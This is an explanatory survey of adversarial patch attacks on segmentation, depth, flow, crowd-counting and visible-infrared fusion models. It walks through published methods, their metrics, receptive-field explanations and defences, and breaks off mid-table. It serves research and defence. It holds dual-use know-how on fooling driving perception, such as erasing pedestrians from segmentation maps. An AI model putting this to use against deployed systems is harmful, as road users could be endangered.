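# Black-box adversarial patch attacks on semantic segmentation and other dense prediction models

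## What is a patch attack on a dense prediction model, and what does "black-box" mean?

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to make a computer vision model fail. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital image, or print it and put it in front of a camera. The first patches targeted classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Later work turned to dense prediction models, which predict a label, a distance or some other value at each location in the image. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's weights, gradients or internal features, and usually works by sending the model images and observing its outputs.

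### What the models output

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with N possible classes, the network produces H × W × N probabilities. The final label map keeps the most probable class at each pixel.

A monocular depth model returns one number per pixel, the estimated distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. An optical-flow model takes two consecutive video frames and returns two numbers per pixel, which give how far the pixel moved horizontally and vertically. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a black-box patch attack that works on both, since both produce continuous values rather than classes, as segmentation does.

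Crowd-counting models typically estimate a density map whose values sum to the number of people in view. Image fusion models combine a colour photograph and an infrared image of the same scene into one picture, meant to keep the photograph's texture and the infrared image's heat information. Some segmentation and crowd-counting models also take such pairs as input. Li, He and colleagues (2026) attacked all three kinds of visible-infrared model with one method in *Adversarial Patch Generation for Visual-Infrared Dense Prediction Tasks via Joint Position-Color Optimization*.

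### The patch equation

A single line describes how a patch enters an image:

X_adv = X ⊙ (1 − M) + X′ ⊙ M

X is the original image and X′ holds the patch's pixel values. M is a binary mask the size of the image, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The patch therefore completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. Li and colleagues write the equation once for the colour image and once for the infrared image, using the same M, so the patch is in the same place in both but has separate pixel values in each. Their patch is a disc whose centre and radius determine M, and a short list of colours determines X′.

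Most earlier adversarial attacks added faint noise to the whole image under a constraint such as ‖X_adv − X‖∞ ≤ ε, which lets the attacker change every pixel by at most a small ε. A patch attack instead limits the area the attacker can change, but not how much each pixel in that area changes. Whole-image noise requires control of the digital image, because an attacker can't physically apply it to every part of a scene, such as the sky. Noise fitted to one image also fails when the camera angle or the light changes, which is the reason *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives for studying patches in driving.

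Some early segmentation work uses a hybrid of a patch and a norm-bounded perturbation. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) computes X + M ⊙ δ, where X is the image, M is a mask and δ is noise with a bounded norm. The mask confines the noise to one part of the image, as with a patch, but the noise is added to the original pixels instead of replacing them.

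### Levels of access

To query the target model is to send it one input and read the output. Attacks differ in whether the attacker can query the model at all, and in what the attacker learns from each query.

| Access | What the attacker has | How the attacker builds the patch |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and gradients of the target | Follows the gradient of a loss with respect to the patch pixels |
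| Score-based | Confidences or other continuous outputs | Tries candidates and keeps those that score better, or estimates a gradient from the differences |
| Decision-based | Final labels only | Searches in the same way, with coarser feedback |
| Transfer | No output from the target; a surrogate model of the attacker's own | Optimises on the surrogate, then applies the patch to the target |

The last three rows are all black-box, so readers can't tell much about how hard an attack was from that term alone. Cheng and colleagues call score-based attacks "soft-label" and decision-based ones "hard-label". A segmentation service may return class probabilities, which allow score-based attacks, or just a coloured label map, which allows only decision-based ones. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen and Shan, 2024) studies the harder, decision-based case.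 Depth and flow models output numbers rather than labels, so anyone who can read their output has score-based access. Google and Clipdrop offer online services that return a depth map for an uploaded picture.

Transfer, which means building the attack on a different network from the target, requires the least from the attacker but can fail badly. In a student project report, *Physical adversarial examples for semantic image segmentation*, Sehwag (2018) tested whole-image noise on 20 street scenes. PSPNet, a segmentation network, kept the original label on only 3.4% of pixels when the noise was built with its own gradients, but on 83% when the noise was built on another network, DeepLabV3+.

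### One image or all of them, any error or a chosen one

An attacker optimises a per-image patch separately for each image. A universal patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so the attacker optimises its average effect over a training set. Li and colleagues' algorithm produces a patch for a single visible-infrared image pair. Cheng and colleagues mainly built universal patches but also ran their method per image. With 30,000 queries and a patch covering 2% of the image, the per-image version caused a depth error of 24.2 metres on the model Monodepth2, against 12.3 metres for the universal version. On the flow model FlowNet2 the gap was far wider, at 41.6 pixels against 2.9. However, the universal attacker makes those queries only once and can then reuse the patch on any number of images.

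The other choice is the goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted one needs a particular wrong output. For a classifier the target is one label. For a segmentation model the attacker must also decide which pixels should change, and Nakka and Salzmann handle this with a second mask F, equal to 1 at the pixels to fool. Their targeted attack minimises

Σ_{j: F_j = 1} J(y_j^target, f(X_adv)_j) + Σ_{j: F_j = 0} J(y_j^clean, f(X_adv)_j)

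Here f(X_adv)_j is the network's prediction at pixel j, and J is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives a label low probability. The first sum moves predictions at the chosen pixels towards the attacker's labels. The second keeps the prediction at every other pixel the same as on the clean image. In the untargeted version, each term in the first sum becomes −J(y_j^clean, f(X_adv)_j), which moves predictions away from their original labels without specifying new ones. In their targeted experiments, Nakka and Salzmann tried to effectively erase moving objects such as cars from the map by making the network label them as the nearest background class.

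Depth attacks fit the distinction less neatly. Cheng and colleagues increase the estimated distance as much as possible, so their attack has a set direction but no target value.

### How papers measure the damage

- **mIoU** (mean intersection over union): for each class, the number of pixels where prediction and reference both show the class, divided by the number where at least one of them does, averaged over classes. A successful attack lowers it.
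- **Recall**: for each class, the share of pixels truly in that class that the model labels correctly, averaged over classes. (The formula printed by Li and colleagues divides by the pixels *predicted* to be in the class, which would give precision. It looks like a slip.)
- **GAME(k)** (grid average mean absolute error), for crowd counting: cut the image into 4^k equal cells, add up the absolute counting errors of the cells, and average over images. A successful attack raises it.
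- **Depth error**: the mean difference between two depth maps, in metres.
- **End-point error**, for optical flow: the mean length, in pixels, of the difference between two flow vectors.

GAME(0) is the ordinary error in the total count. Higher values of k also include errors that cancel out in the total. For example, a model that counts ten people too few in one quarter of the image and ten too many in another has a GAME(0) of zero and a GAME(1) of 20.

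Two papers can report the same metric but measure it against different references. Li and colleagues compare crowd counts with the true counts. Nakka and Salzmann compare the attacked segmentation with the same network's prediction on the clean image, so the network's ordinary mistakes don't count. Cheng and colleagues compare against the model's output when a plain black patch sits in the same place, and they measure only the patched area. This removes most of the harm caused by covering part of the scene. When the reference is human annotation, a paper needs a separate control for occlusion, normally a patch of the same size with random position and colours. Without one, a drop in mIoU combines the effects of the search and of occlusion.

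### From classifiers to segmentation

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the modern patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They trained a universal, targeted patch by maximising the expected log-probability of a chosen class over random training images, positions, scales and rotations. In their best-known demonstration, the VGG16 network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the network's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

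They also ran what they called a black-box attack, training the patch on four classifiers and testing it on a fifth. This is a transfer attack in the terms of the table above. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the optimised patches. The patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues attributed their result to how classification works. A picture may contain several objects but has one correct label, so the network learns to find the most salient thing in it, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a segmentation model to label a toaster patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the image.

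The first tests on segmentation partly supported this guess. Sehwag confined white-box perturbations to the pixels of a car, and then to a poster-sized area on its back, and found that the labels changed only nearby. Nakka and Salzmann found that in some networks the effect could reach well beyond the patch. They placed a universal perturbation at the centre of the image, trained it on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and tested it on 400 others. It covered 2.3% of the image and changed 60% of all pixel labels in the network PSANet, but only 4% in the older FCN. The perturbation was not faint, because the loose norm bound let it change pixel values by up to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

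Later attacks used patches that replace pixels outright. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (WACV 2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues optimised untargeted white-box patches on Cityscapes, in a driving simulator and on a printed billboard. The patches worked notably less well in the real world than on digital images. In a longer evaluation submitted in January 2022, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues reported that the damage often stayed close to the patch.

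### The 2022 feasibility study

In May 2022, Kontár and Horváth wrote in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* that they knew of no successful *direct* patch attack on segmentation, meaning one where the patch lies on the object it is supposed to disguise. That claim is defensible because Nesti and colleagues scored only pixels outside the patch, and Sehwag's perturbed car, the nearest precedent, was coursework. But elsewhere in the paper, Kontár and Horváth omit "direct" and say they know of no patch attacks on segmentation at all, which is wrong, since their own introduction cites Nakka and Salzmann.

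All their attacks were white-box. They began with a small U-Net, a common segmentation architecture, trained to tell cubes, spheres and cylinders from the background in computer-generated scenes. For each of 100 test images, they optimised a patch to make the network either relabel an object, such as a cube as a sphere, or match an output map drawn by hand. They report that 95% of output pixels changed as intended. They don't say whether that figure includes background pixels that were supposed to stay the same, which would raise it.

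Next they tried a printed patch, the only one of their patches meant to work on more than one image. They optimised it over simulated views of one arrangement of objects, varying the camera angle, distance and lighting. They then printed it and stuck it on a real cylinder, which the network relabelled as a cube. They show only one example and say that a more thorough study is needed.

The street-scene experiments used Cityscapes and two pretrained networks, DeepLabV3 and MobileNetV3, with each patch placed in the middle of the object it attacked. One patch removed a pedestrian from the predicted segmentation map, and another made the network predict a wall across the road. In the most striking case, a 2 × 2 pixel patch on the lamp of a parked car changed the labels of 7,461 pixels in DeepLabV3's output. There was no random-patch control, but covering four pixels is very unlikely to change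 that many labels through occlusion alone. The main weakness is that these are hand-picked examples, with no success rate reported over the dataset.

The "generality" in the title means a patch's ability to produce *any* output map the attacker might want, not its ability to work on unseen images. Kontár and Horváth argue by counting that a patch can't do this. A region of W × H pixels with D classes has D^(WH) possible label maps. A network built from the usual piecewise-linear units divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. They take the number of regions a patch can reach as an upper limit on the number of different maps it can produce. For a 2 × 2 patch on DeepLabV3, the limit is about 10^584. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, that is enough to set every label in a square of at most 21 × 21 pixels. For a 20 × 20 patch, the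 square grows to 194 × 194.

One step in the proof is loose, because the winning class can also change inside a single linear region, wherever the scores of two classes cross. The conclusion still holds, and a simpler count strengthens it. A 2 × 2 patch in 8-bit colour consists of twelve numbers with 256 possible values each, which gives about 8 × 10^28 possible patches. For a given image and position, that is enough to choose the labels of at most 22 pixels freely. So the patch on the car lamp altered thousands of labels, but its maker had very little control over what most of them became. That is acceptable to an untargeted attacker, but someone who wants a particular false scene has to hope that the patch can produce it. Kontár and Horváth left open which label maps a patch can produce.

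## How can a patch change predictions for pixels it does not cover?

A segmentation network labels each pixel partly from its surroundings. For example, a grey region is probably road if there are cars on it and probably sky if it is above rooftops. This context makes the network more accurate, but it also lets a patch change the labels of pixels some distance away. How far the effect reaches depends on how the network moves information across the image.

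### How a local change spreads

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input, often 3 × 3. If one pixel changes, the first layer's outputs change in a 3 × 3 block around it, the second layer's in a 5 × 5 block, and so on. The part of the image that can influence a given output is that output's receptive field. Its width r grows with each layer ℓ:

r_ℓ = r_{ℓ−1} + (k_ℓ − 1) · d_ℓ · (s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_{ℓ−1}), with r_0 = 1

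A patch can change the prediction for a pixel it does not cover only if it overlaps that pixel's receptive field, the area of the image that the prediction depends on. Wider windows, larger strides (the step from one window to the next) and larger dilations (the spacing between the inputs that a window samples) all widen the receptive field. Four 3 × 3 layers with a stride and dilation of 1 have a receptive field 9 pixels wide. With a stride of 2, it is 31 pixels wide. DeepLabV3 uses large dilations, which helps explain how the 2 × 2 patch made by Kontár and Horváth could affect thousands of pixels.

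Influence is usually strongest near the centre of the receptive field and fades towards its edges. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this "effective" receptive field in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. They summed the class outputs at the central pixel, took the gradient of that sum with respect to every input pixel, and averaged over 1,000 images. They call these outputs probabilities but presumably used the raw scores, because probabilities sum to 1 and the gradient would be zero. The effective field was fairly small for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and covered almost the whole image for ViT, a transformer.

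Some networks add a module that pools features over large areas. PSPNet, for example, averages them over the whole image and over a few coarse grids, then attaches the averages to the features at every position. If a patch changes the features at n of N positions by Δ on average, the whole-image average shifts by (n/N)Δ. Every position receives this shift regardless of its distance from the patch, but the shift is smaller when the patch is small.

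With attention, the new features at position i are a weighted average of features from all positions:

y_i = Σ_j M_ij v_j, where M_ij = exp(A_ij) / Σ_m exp(A_im)

The score A_ij measures how well a vector computed at position i matches another computed at position j. The attacker can choose pixels that raise the patch's scores, so the patch's weight is not tied to its area. If 1,024 positions have equal scores, each gets about 0.1% of the weight, but a position whose score is 6.9 higher than the rest gets about half.

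### What this means for placement

The best place for a patch may be outside the object that the attacker wants the network to misread. For example, a patch on a wall beside a car may work better than one on the car's door, depending on the network and the scene.

Moving the patch slightly can also change the result abruptly. A pixel's label changes only when another class outscores the leading one, so a slight change in the features can relabel a whole region where two classes are nearly tied. Transformers cut the image into a fixed grid of squares, and moving the patch by a few pixels changes which squares it falls in. The patch may also cover or uncover context that the network was using. Nakka and Salzmann had this kind of difficulty with their universal perturbation, which they fixed at the centre because learning its position proved unstable. Later black-box attacks search for positions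 with gradient-free methods such as differential evolution.

The most detailed data on how a patch's position affects an attack comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) records over 100 million ResNet-50 predictions with patches at different locations, and reports stable "hot-spots" where patches do more damage. These hot-spots may not carry over to segmentation, because a classifier predicts one label for the whole image rather than one per pixel.

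### Indirect attacks

In their main experiments, Nakka and Salzmann required M ⊙ F = 0, so that the perturbation mask M and the fooling mask F never overlap. To erase people and vehicles from the segmentation map, they perturbed only pixels of static classes, such as road, building and sky. Their universal perturbation did not have this restriction and could change labels anywhere, including underneath itself.

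They tested this white-box attack on 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles filled at least 8% of the frame. To see how far the effect reached, they kept the perturbation at least d pixels away from every person or vehicle. The table gives the share of targeted pixels to which the model assigned the attacker's label.

| Network | Source of context | d = 0 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
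| FCN | Ordinary convolutions | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolutions | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pooling | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN, DANet, PSPNet and PSANet share the same ResNet backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, so the differences between them come mostly from the layers after it. A deep ResNet has a theoretical receptive field several hundred pixels wide, yet FCN was almost immune at 50 pixels, so the effective receptive field evidently matters more than the theoretical one. The decline along each row is harder to interpret, because a larger d also leaves the attacker less area to perturb.

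In Nakka and Salzmann's results, a network's vulnerability seems to depend more on its use of context than on its accuracy, although they conclude that more accurate networks are more vulnerable. DRN had the lowest mIoU on clean images, 0.64 against FCN's 0.66, but was easier to attack than FCN.

The perturbations in this test filled most of the static scene, far more than a patch would. A second experiment searched for the places where a perturbation was most effective. Nakka and Salzmann divided the static area into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and added a penalty, λ Σ_t ‖M_t ⊙ δ‖₂, where M_t is the mask of block t and δ is the perturbation. This penalty pushes the perturbation across a whole block to zero unless that block contributes enough to the attack. They kept the blocks with the largest remaining perturbation and optimised again. With the perturbation limited to about 5% of the static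 area, the attack succeeded on 44% of targeted pixels in PSANet and 21% in PSPNet, compared with 1% in FCN. They also report repeating the experiment on Pascal VOC, but the preprint gives results identical to those for Cityscapes, which looks like a copying error.

### IPatch

Mirsky (2021), in *IPatch*, replaced pixels outright instead of adding bounded noise, and tried to make the model predict a chosen class at a chosen location far from the patch. His optimiser adjusted the patch until the predicted probabilities in a small target region matched those the attacker wanted. To make a universal patch, he averaged the loss over images, patch positions and sizes. Optimising for every position at once converged slowly, so he began with small shifts and widened the range one pixel at a time.

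The detailed tests used 360 × 480 street scenes from the CamVid dataset and a white-box attack. In the standard setting, a patch 80 pixels wide had to change the prediction for a target region 20 pixels wide near the middle of the image. Mirsky counted a success when at least 80% of the target took the chosen class, and excluded images where the target already had that class. Patches made for a single image succeeded about 65% of the time for "building" and 50% for "tree". On clean images, the network predicted "building" at that spot 0.3% of the time and never predicted "tree". Patches had to be around 60 to 75 pixels wide to work, and nearly all patches 100 pixels wide worked. As Mirsky moved the patch from near the centre towards the bottom-right corner, the attack stayed strong for about 62% of the way, then dropped sharply for "tree" and "sky".

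Mirsky argues that the patch imitates context. A row of buildings on one side of a street makes buildings on the other side more likely, and a patch can supply the same evidence. Two of his observations support this. The attack failed on blank images, which provide no surrounding scene, and it worked better for classes that were plausible at the target location. For example, "road" was easy to produce anywhere below the horizon, but "building" was hard to produce at the top centre.

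*IPatch* reports a success rate of up to 93%, but Mirsky did not clip the patches' pixel values to the valid range. He states this in the journal version (Mirsky, 2023) but not in the 2021 version. The patches could therefore contain values that no printer could produce and no ordinary image file could store. The experiments show that the networks have long-range pathways an attacker could use, but they don't show how effective a clipped patch would be, which Mirsky leaves to future work.

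Mirsky's comparison of architectures suggests that more context doesn't always make a network more vulnerable. PSPNet was the least vulnerable, and FPN and Unet++, which combine features from several scales, were the most vulnerable. This doesn't directly contradict Nakka and Salzmann, whose baseline was the much more local FCN. Dilution may also have protected PSPNet, since an 80-pixel patch covers less than 4% of a CamVid image. In Nakka and Salzmann's universal test, PSPNet lost 11% of its labels when the perturbation covered 2.3% of the image and 83% when it covered 9%. Mirsky's comparison was quick, though, with ten images per network and three minutes of optimisation for each.

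### The attention-refinement study

Yuan and colleagues tested the role of context on newer networks, including transformers. They used ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, and optimised a 150 × 150 patch in the corner of each image with a white-box attack. The attacker wanted to impose a complete false label map, of one of two kinds:

- **Permute** replaces each class in the true map with a randomly chosen class that is absent from the image. Every outline stays where it was, which makes the error harder for a person to spot.
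- **Strip** replaces the whole map with horizontal stripes of absent classes.

The score is the mIoU between the prediction and the attacker's map, in per cent, so a high value means a successful attack. Merely covering part of the scene would hardly raise the score, since occlusion alone does not steer predictions towards the attacker's labels. In the table, the head is the part of the network that turns the backbone's features into a label map.

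| Head and backbone | Attention | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | None | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | None | 7.01 | 7.05 |
| FPN, PoolFormer | None | 9.57 | 9.47 |
| UPerNet, Swin | Local | 20.81 | 16.52 |
| SeMask, Swin | Local | 29.25 | 26.11 |
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | Global | 40.42 | 38.66 |
| Segmenter, ViT | Global | 74.57 | 64.21 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | Global | 79.16 | 85.11 |

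Swin, which limits attention to windows within the image, fell between ConvNeXt and ViT in both effective receptive field and vulnerability. Yuan and colleagues conclude that wider receptive fields make networks more vulnerable, and that attention is the main reason.

For whole-map targets like these, the patch's position mattered only moderately. On the transformer SegFormer, Permute scores ranged from 46.6 to 49.3 with the patch in one of the four corners, and the score was 52.4 with it in the centre. These scores are averages over many images, so the differences within a single scene could be much larger.

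#### Is attention the cause?

Most rows in the table differ in several ways at once, which makes their ordering hard to interpret. ViT and ConvNeXt, for example, also differ in how they process detail at different scales. The three UPerNet rows at least use the same head. ConvNeXt and Swin are fairly similar, since ConvNeXt's designers modelled its layout on Swin, and the Permute score rises from 6 for ConvNeXt to 21 for Swin. The jump to 79 for DeiT is harder to attribute to one change, because DeiT drops both Swin's windows and its multi-scale structure. Nonlocal is also useful evidence because it adds global attention to a convolutional network. It scores 40, compared with 7 for FCN, though their ResNets differ in depth.

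Nakka and Salzmann's results suggest that global attention does not always make a network more vulnerable to remote patches. DANet uses attention over all positions, yet with their largest universal perturbation it lost 42% of its labels, half as many as PSPNet, which uses pooling instead. A wide reach seems to make remote attacks possible, and attention is one very effective way to get it. Global attention may not make networks more vulnerable in other tasks either. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which Swin's local attention was less robust than global attention to noise over the whole image. They suggest that global attention lets a classifier use undamaged parts of the image, whereas in segmentation it spreads local damage to other pixels that the network must label.

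#### The proposed fix

The best causal evidence comes from their defence, which changes the attention and leaves the rest of the architecture alone. Its first part, Max Attention Suppression, squashes the scores before the network turns them into weights:

A′ = ½ · (A / (1 + |A|) + 1) · log((N − 1) · T / (1 − T))

The new scores lie between zero and the logarithm on the right, so no single attention weight can exceed T. Yuan and colleagues chose T = 0.3. The second part, Random Attention Dropout, randomly sets half the weights to zero during both training and inference.

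On UPerNet with DeiT, the defence lowered the Permute score from 79 to 52 and the Strip score from 85 to 48. On Nonlocal, it lowered the Permute score from 40 to 15. Clean mIoU dropped by less than one point on all five networks in that comparison. Nearly all the benefit came from the cap. On SegFormer, the cap alone cut the Permute score from 49.3 to 34.1, and adding dropout lowered it only to 33.7. In an untargeted test on Cityscapes, the defence did about as well as a form of adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and took roughly a third of the training time.

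These results support a causal role for attention, but part of the defence's gain could come from making the search for an effective patch harder rather than from blocking the patch's influence. The squashing function flattens out for large scores, which weakens the gradients that a white-box attack follows. The defence kept its advantage against AutoAttack, a suite that includes a gradient-free method, where SegFormer's Permute score fell from 58 to 39. Two attacks designed against the defence were weaker than the ordinary one, so they were not a strong test of it.

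The guarantee is also limited because the cap applies to each position separately, and a patch usually covers many positions. On a 32 × 32 feature map with T = 0.3, a patch covering a 9 × 9 block could still receive up to 97% of the total weight.

### Why the covered pixels should be left out

Any measure taken over the whole image mixes the effect under the patch with the effect elsewhere. If a patch covers a share a of the image, the share of labels that change is

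c = a · c_under + (1 − a) · c_outside

When a patch strongly affects pixels it does not cover, including the covered pixels in the total makes little difference. Nakka and Salzmann's universal perturbation covered 2.3% of the image and changed 60% of PSANet's labels, so at least 59% of the uncovered pixels must have changed labels. For FCN, it changed only 4% of all labels, and as few as 1.7% of the uncovered pixels could have changed.

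Covered pixels can also distort the score. If a patch hides a piece of road, those pixels are still labelled "road", so predicting anything else there counts as an error even though the road is no longer visible. The distortion can be large with mIoU because every class counts equally. A patch that hides most of the pixels of a rare class can ruin that class's score without affecting predictions elsewhere. A position search that rewards any drop in mIoU may therefore favour covering small objects over finding positions where the patch changes predictions far away.

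The same problem affects the low scores in Yuan and colleagues' table. They don't say that they excluded covered pixels from the mIoU. In a 512 × 512 image, a common size for ADE20K, their patch would cover 8.6% of the pixels, and an attacker who controlled only the predictions for those pixels could still score several points. The 5 to 10 points scored against networks without attention may therefore reflect little or no effect outside the patch.

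The defence looks much weaker when accuracy is measured against the true labels, leaving out covered pixels. Without an attack, SegFormer labelled 82% of pixels correctly. Under the Permute attack, it labelled 8% of the uncovered pixels correctly without the defence and 14% with it. The defence made it harder for the attacker to make the model output a chosen segmentation map, but the patch still corrupted most of the output.

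## What quantity does the attack try to maximise?

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or doesn't, but a 640 × 480 segmentation map has 307,200 labels, and almost any patch changes some but not all of them. Researchers who want a yes-or-no measure of success therefore have to choose a threshold. Mirsky's threshold was 80% of a small target region, while a well-known white-box attack that adds noise to the whole image aims to make 99% of all labels wrong. Li and colleagues' search algorithm stops early once "the attack is successful", but they never define success.

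A gradient-free search needs a way to tell which of two patches is better, though it doesn't need a threshold. The fitness function makes this comparison possible by reducing the model's whole output to one number. The choice of number matters because the search keeps any patch that raises it, even if that patch doesn't cause the damage the attacker wanted.

### Equal errors, unequal scores

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 90 show road and 10 show a pedestrian, and the model labels all of them correctly. The table shows how three attacks would change the scores.

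| Effect of the attack | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 pedestrian pixels become road | 90% | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 road pixels become pedestrian | 90% | 80/90 = 0.89 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 road pixel becomes bus | 99% | 89/90 = 0.99 | 10/10 = 1 | 0.66 or 0.99 |

The first two attacks change ten labels each, so a search that maximises pixel error would rank them equally. A search that minimises mIoU would rank the first much higher, because it makes the pedestrian disappear from the prediction.

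The third row depends on which classes the average includes. The image contains no bus, so labelling even one pixel as bus gives that class an IoU of zero. If the average includes every class that appears in either map, that pixel lowers mIoU to 0.66, a larger drop than ten false pedestrian pixels cause. If it includes only the classes present in the image, mIoU stays at 0.99. Li and colleagues' formula averages over the dataset's annotated classes, but they don't explain how they treat a class that is missing from an image.

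Papers normally avoid this problem by adding up the pixels of each class over the whole test set before dividing. That creates a different difficulty for an attacker, who works on one image at a time and can't compute the final score from it. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, get around it with an upper bound:

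mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σ_s TP_s / N_s

K is the number of classes, N_s is the number of pixels that truly belong to class s, and TP_s is how many of those the model labels correctly. The right-hand side is a sum over pixels, so the attacker can reduce it image by image. Each correct pixel of class s has weight 1/N_s, so a pedestrian pixel in the example counts as much as nine road pixels. But the bound ignores false positives. It is 0.50 for the first attack in the table, close to the true value of 0.45, but 0.94 for the second, far above the true value of 0.69. An attacker who minimises the bound will therefore undervalue making the model label other pixels as pedestrian.

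Croce and colleagues tested the same loss with and without these class weights, in a white-box attack with whole-image noise. Against one adversarially trained network on Pascal VOC, at their largest noise level, the unweighted version, designed to lower pixel accuracy, reduced it to 31.5% and mIoU to 10.3%. The weighted version, designed to lower mIoU, reduced it to 6.7%, but reduced pixel accuracy only to 36.9%.

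Pixel accuracy can also make a model look much safer than it is. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten white-box attacks on each image and kept the most damaging result. One PSPNet trained only on attacked images labelled 46% of Pascal VOC pixels correctly, but only 9% when they excluded the background. They recommend also averaging mIoU scores computed for each image, which gives small objects more influence. On that measure, even the networks with the highest pixel accuracy under attack were vulnerable, apparently because their training had protected large objects at the expense of small ones.

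### Why confidences don't settle the matter

When the model returns confidences, the attacker can use them to detect progress before any label changes. An obvious fitness function is the average cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a pixel's true class. This works well for classifiers but badly for segmentation.

The average cross-entropy over thousands of pixels can keep rising while the number of wrong labels stays the same, because pixels that are already mislabelled can still add to it. Suppose that at one pixel p, the probability of the correct class, falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and another class takes the remaining 0.6. The label flips, and the pixel's cross-entropy rises by 0.81. At a second pixel, which is already mislabelled, p falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The label map doesn't change there, but the pixel's cross-entropy rises by 2.30.

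Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace the logarithm with an adjustable loss:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0 the loss is 1 − p, so the first pixel adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.009. Values below zero give still more weight to pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence. Matyasko and colleagues found that no fixed q was best for every dataset, network and noise level, so they start with q below zero and raise it towards 1 during the attack.

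Their attack is white-box and uses whole-image noise, but a black-box search that ranks patches by average cross-entropy would have the same bias. Croce and colleagues also use a masked loss, which counts only the pixels that are still correct, but this remedy would not carry over to black-box search. The masked loss provides a useful gradient, but it would be a poor fitness function because a pixel's contribution drops to zero when its label flips, so a successful flip would lower the patch's score.

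### The fitness function for visible-infrared models

Li and colleagues, who call their method AP-PCO, score each candidate patch with

J = α · E + (1 − α) · S

E measures the damage to the model's output, S measures how little the patch alters the input images, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The attack searches for the patch position and colours that give the highest J.

E has a different definition for each task. For segmentation it is

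E_seg = 100 − 100 · mIoU

so it runs from 0 for a perfect map to 100 for one with no correct overlap. For crowd counting it is the change in the estimated number of people:

E_count = |count(X_adv) − count(X)|

For image fusion it combines three measures of difference between the fused image and the original inputs:

E_fus = 20 · L_inten + 20 · L_grad + 10 · (1 − SSIM)

Li and colleagues don't define the first two losses. In fusion research, L_inten usually measures the difference at each pixel between the fused image's brightness and that of the brighter input, and L_grad does the same for edge sharpness. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

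The stealth term, used for segmentation and crowd counting, is

S = PSNR_vis + PSNR_inf + 20 · (SSIM_vis + SSIM_inf)

where the subscripts refer to the visible and infrared images. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) for 8-bit images, in decibels, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the clean and the patched image.

The fusion objective has no stealth term. Li and colleagues argue that SSIM and PSNR already measure how well fusion works, so adding them again would mix up damage and stealth. But these are different comparisons, because stealth depends on how the patch changes the *inputs* and damage on how it changes the *fused output*. A more basic problem is that E_fus rises even when the fusion model works as intended, because a perfect fusion of two patched images would contain the patch and so differ from the clean inputs.

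### What the attacker has to know

| Term | What it compares | Human labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| E_count | The model's count with the patch and without it | No |
| E_seg | The model's label map and an annotated map | Yes, as defined |
| E_fus | The fused image and the clean inputs | No |
| S | The patched inputs and the clean inputs | No |

E_count takes one extra query, on the clean image pair. S takes no queries, since the attacker can compute it from the images alone. E_seg is harder to obtain because Li and colleagues define mIoU over manually annotated classes and mention no other reference for the search. An attacker can download the annotations for images from a public dataset, but would have to label every pixel of a new street scene by hand.

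Without human labels, a practical substitute is the model's own prediction on the clean image, which takes one query to obtain. This changes the objective slightly, because any label that differs from the clean prediction then counts as a success, even if the patch has corrected it. The change makes little difference for an accurate model, but it could matter for Openress, the visible-infrared network that Li and colleagues used for most of their segmentation ablations, which has a clean mIoU of only 24.4%. For depth and optical flow, the black-patch comparison that Cheng and colleagues use requires no human labels.

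### How much stealth costs

Li and colleagues set α = 1 in their main experiments, which removes S from the score, so the search maximises damage alone. They then tried α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The next table gives their segmentation results on Openress, with E, S and J calculated from the reported averages. The last column scores all three patches at α = 0.5 so that they can be compared.

| α used in the search | mIoU | E | PSNR, visible / infrared | SSIM, visible / infrared | S | J at α = 0.5 |
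|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
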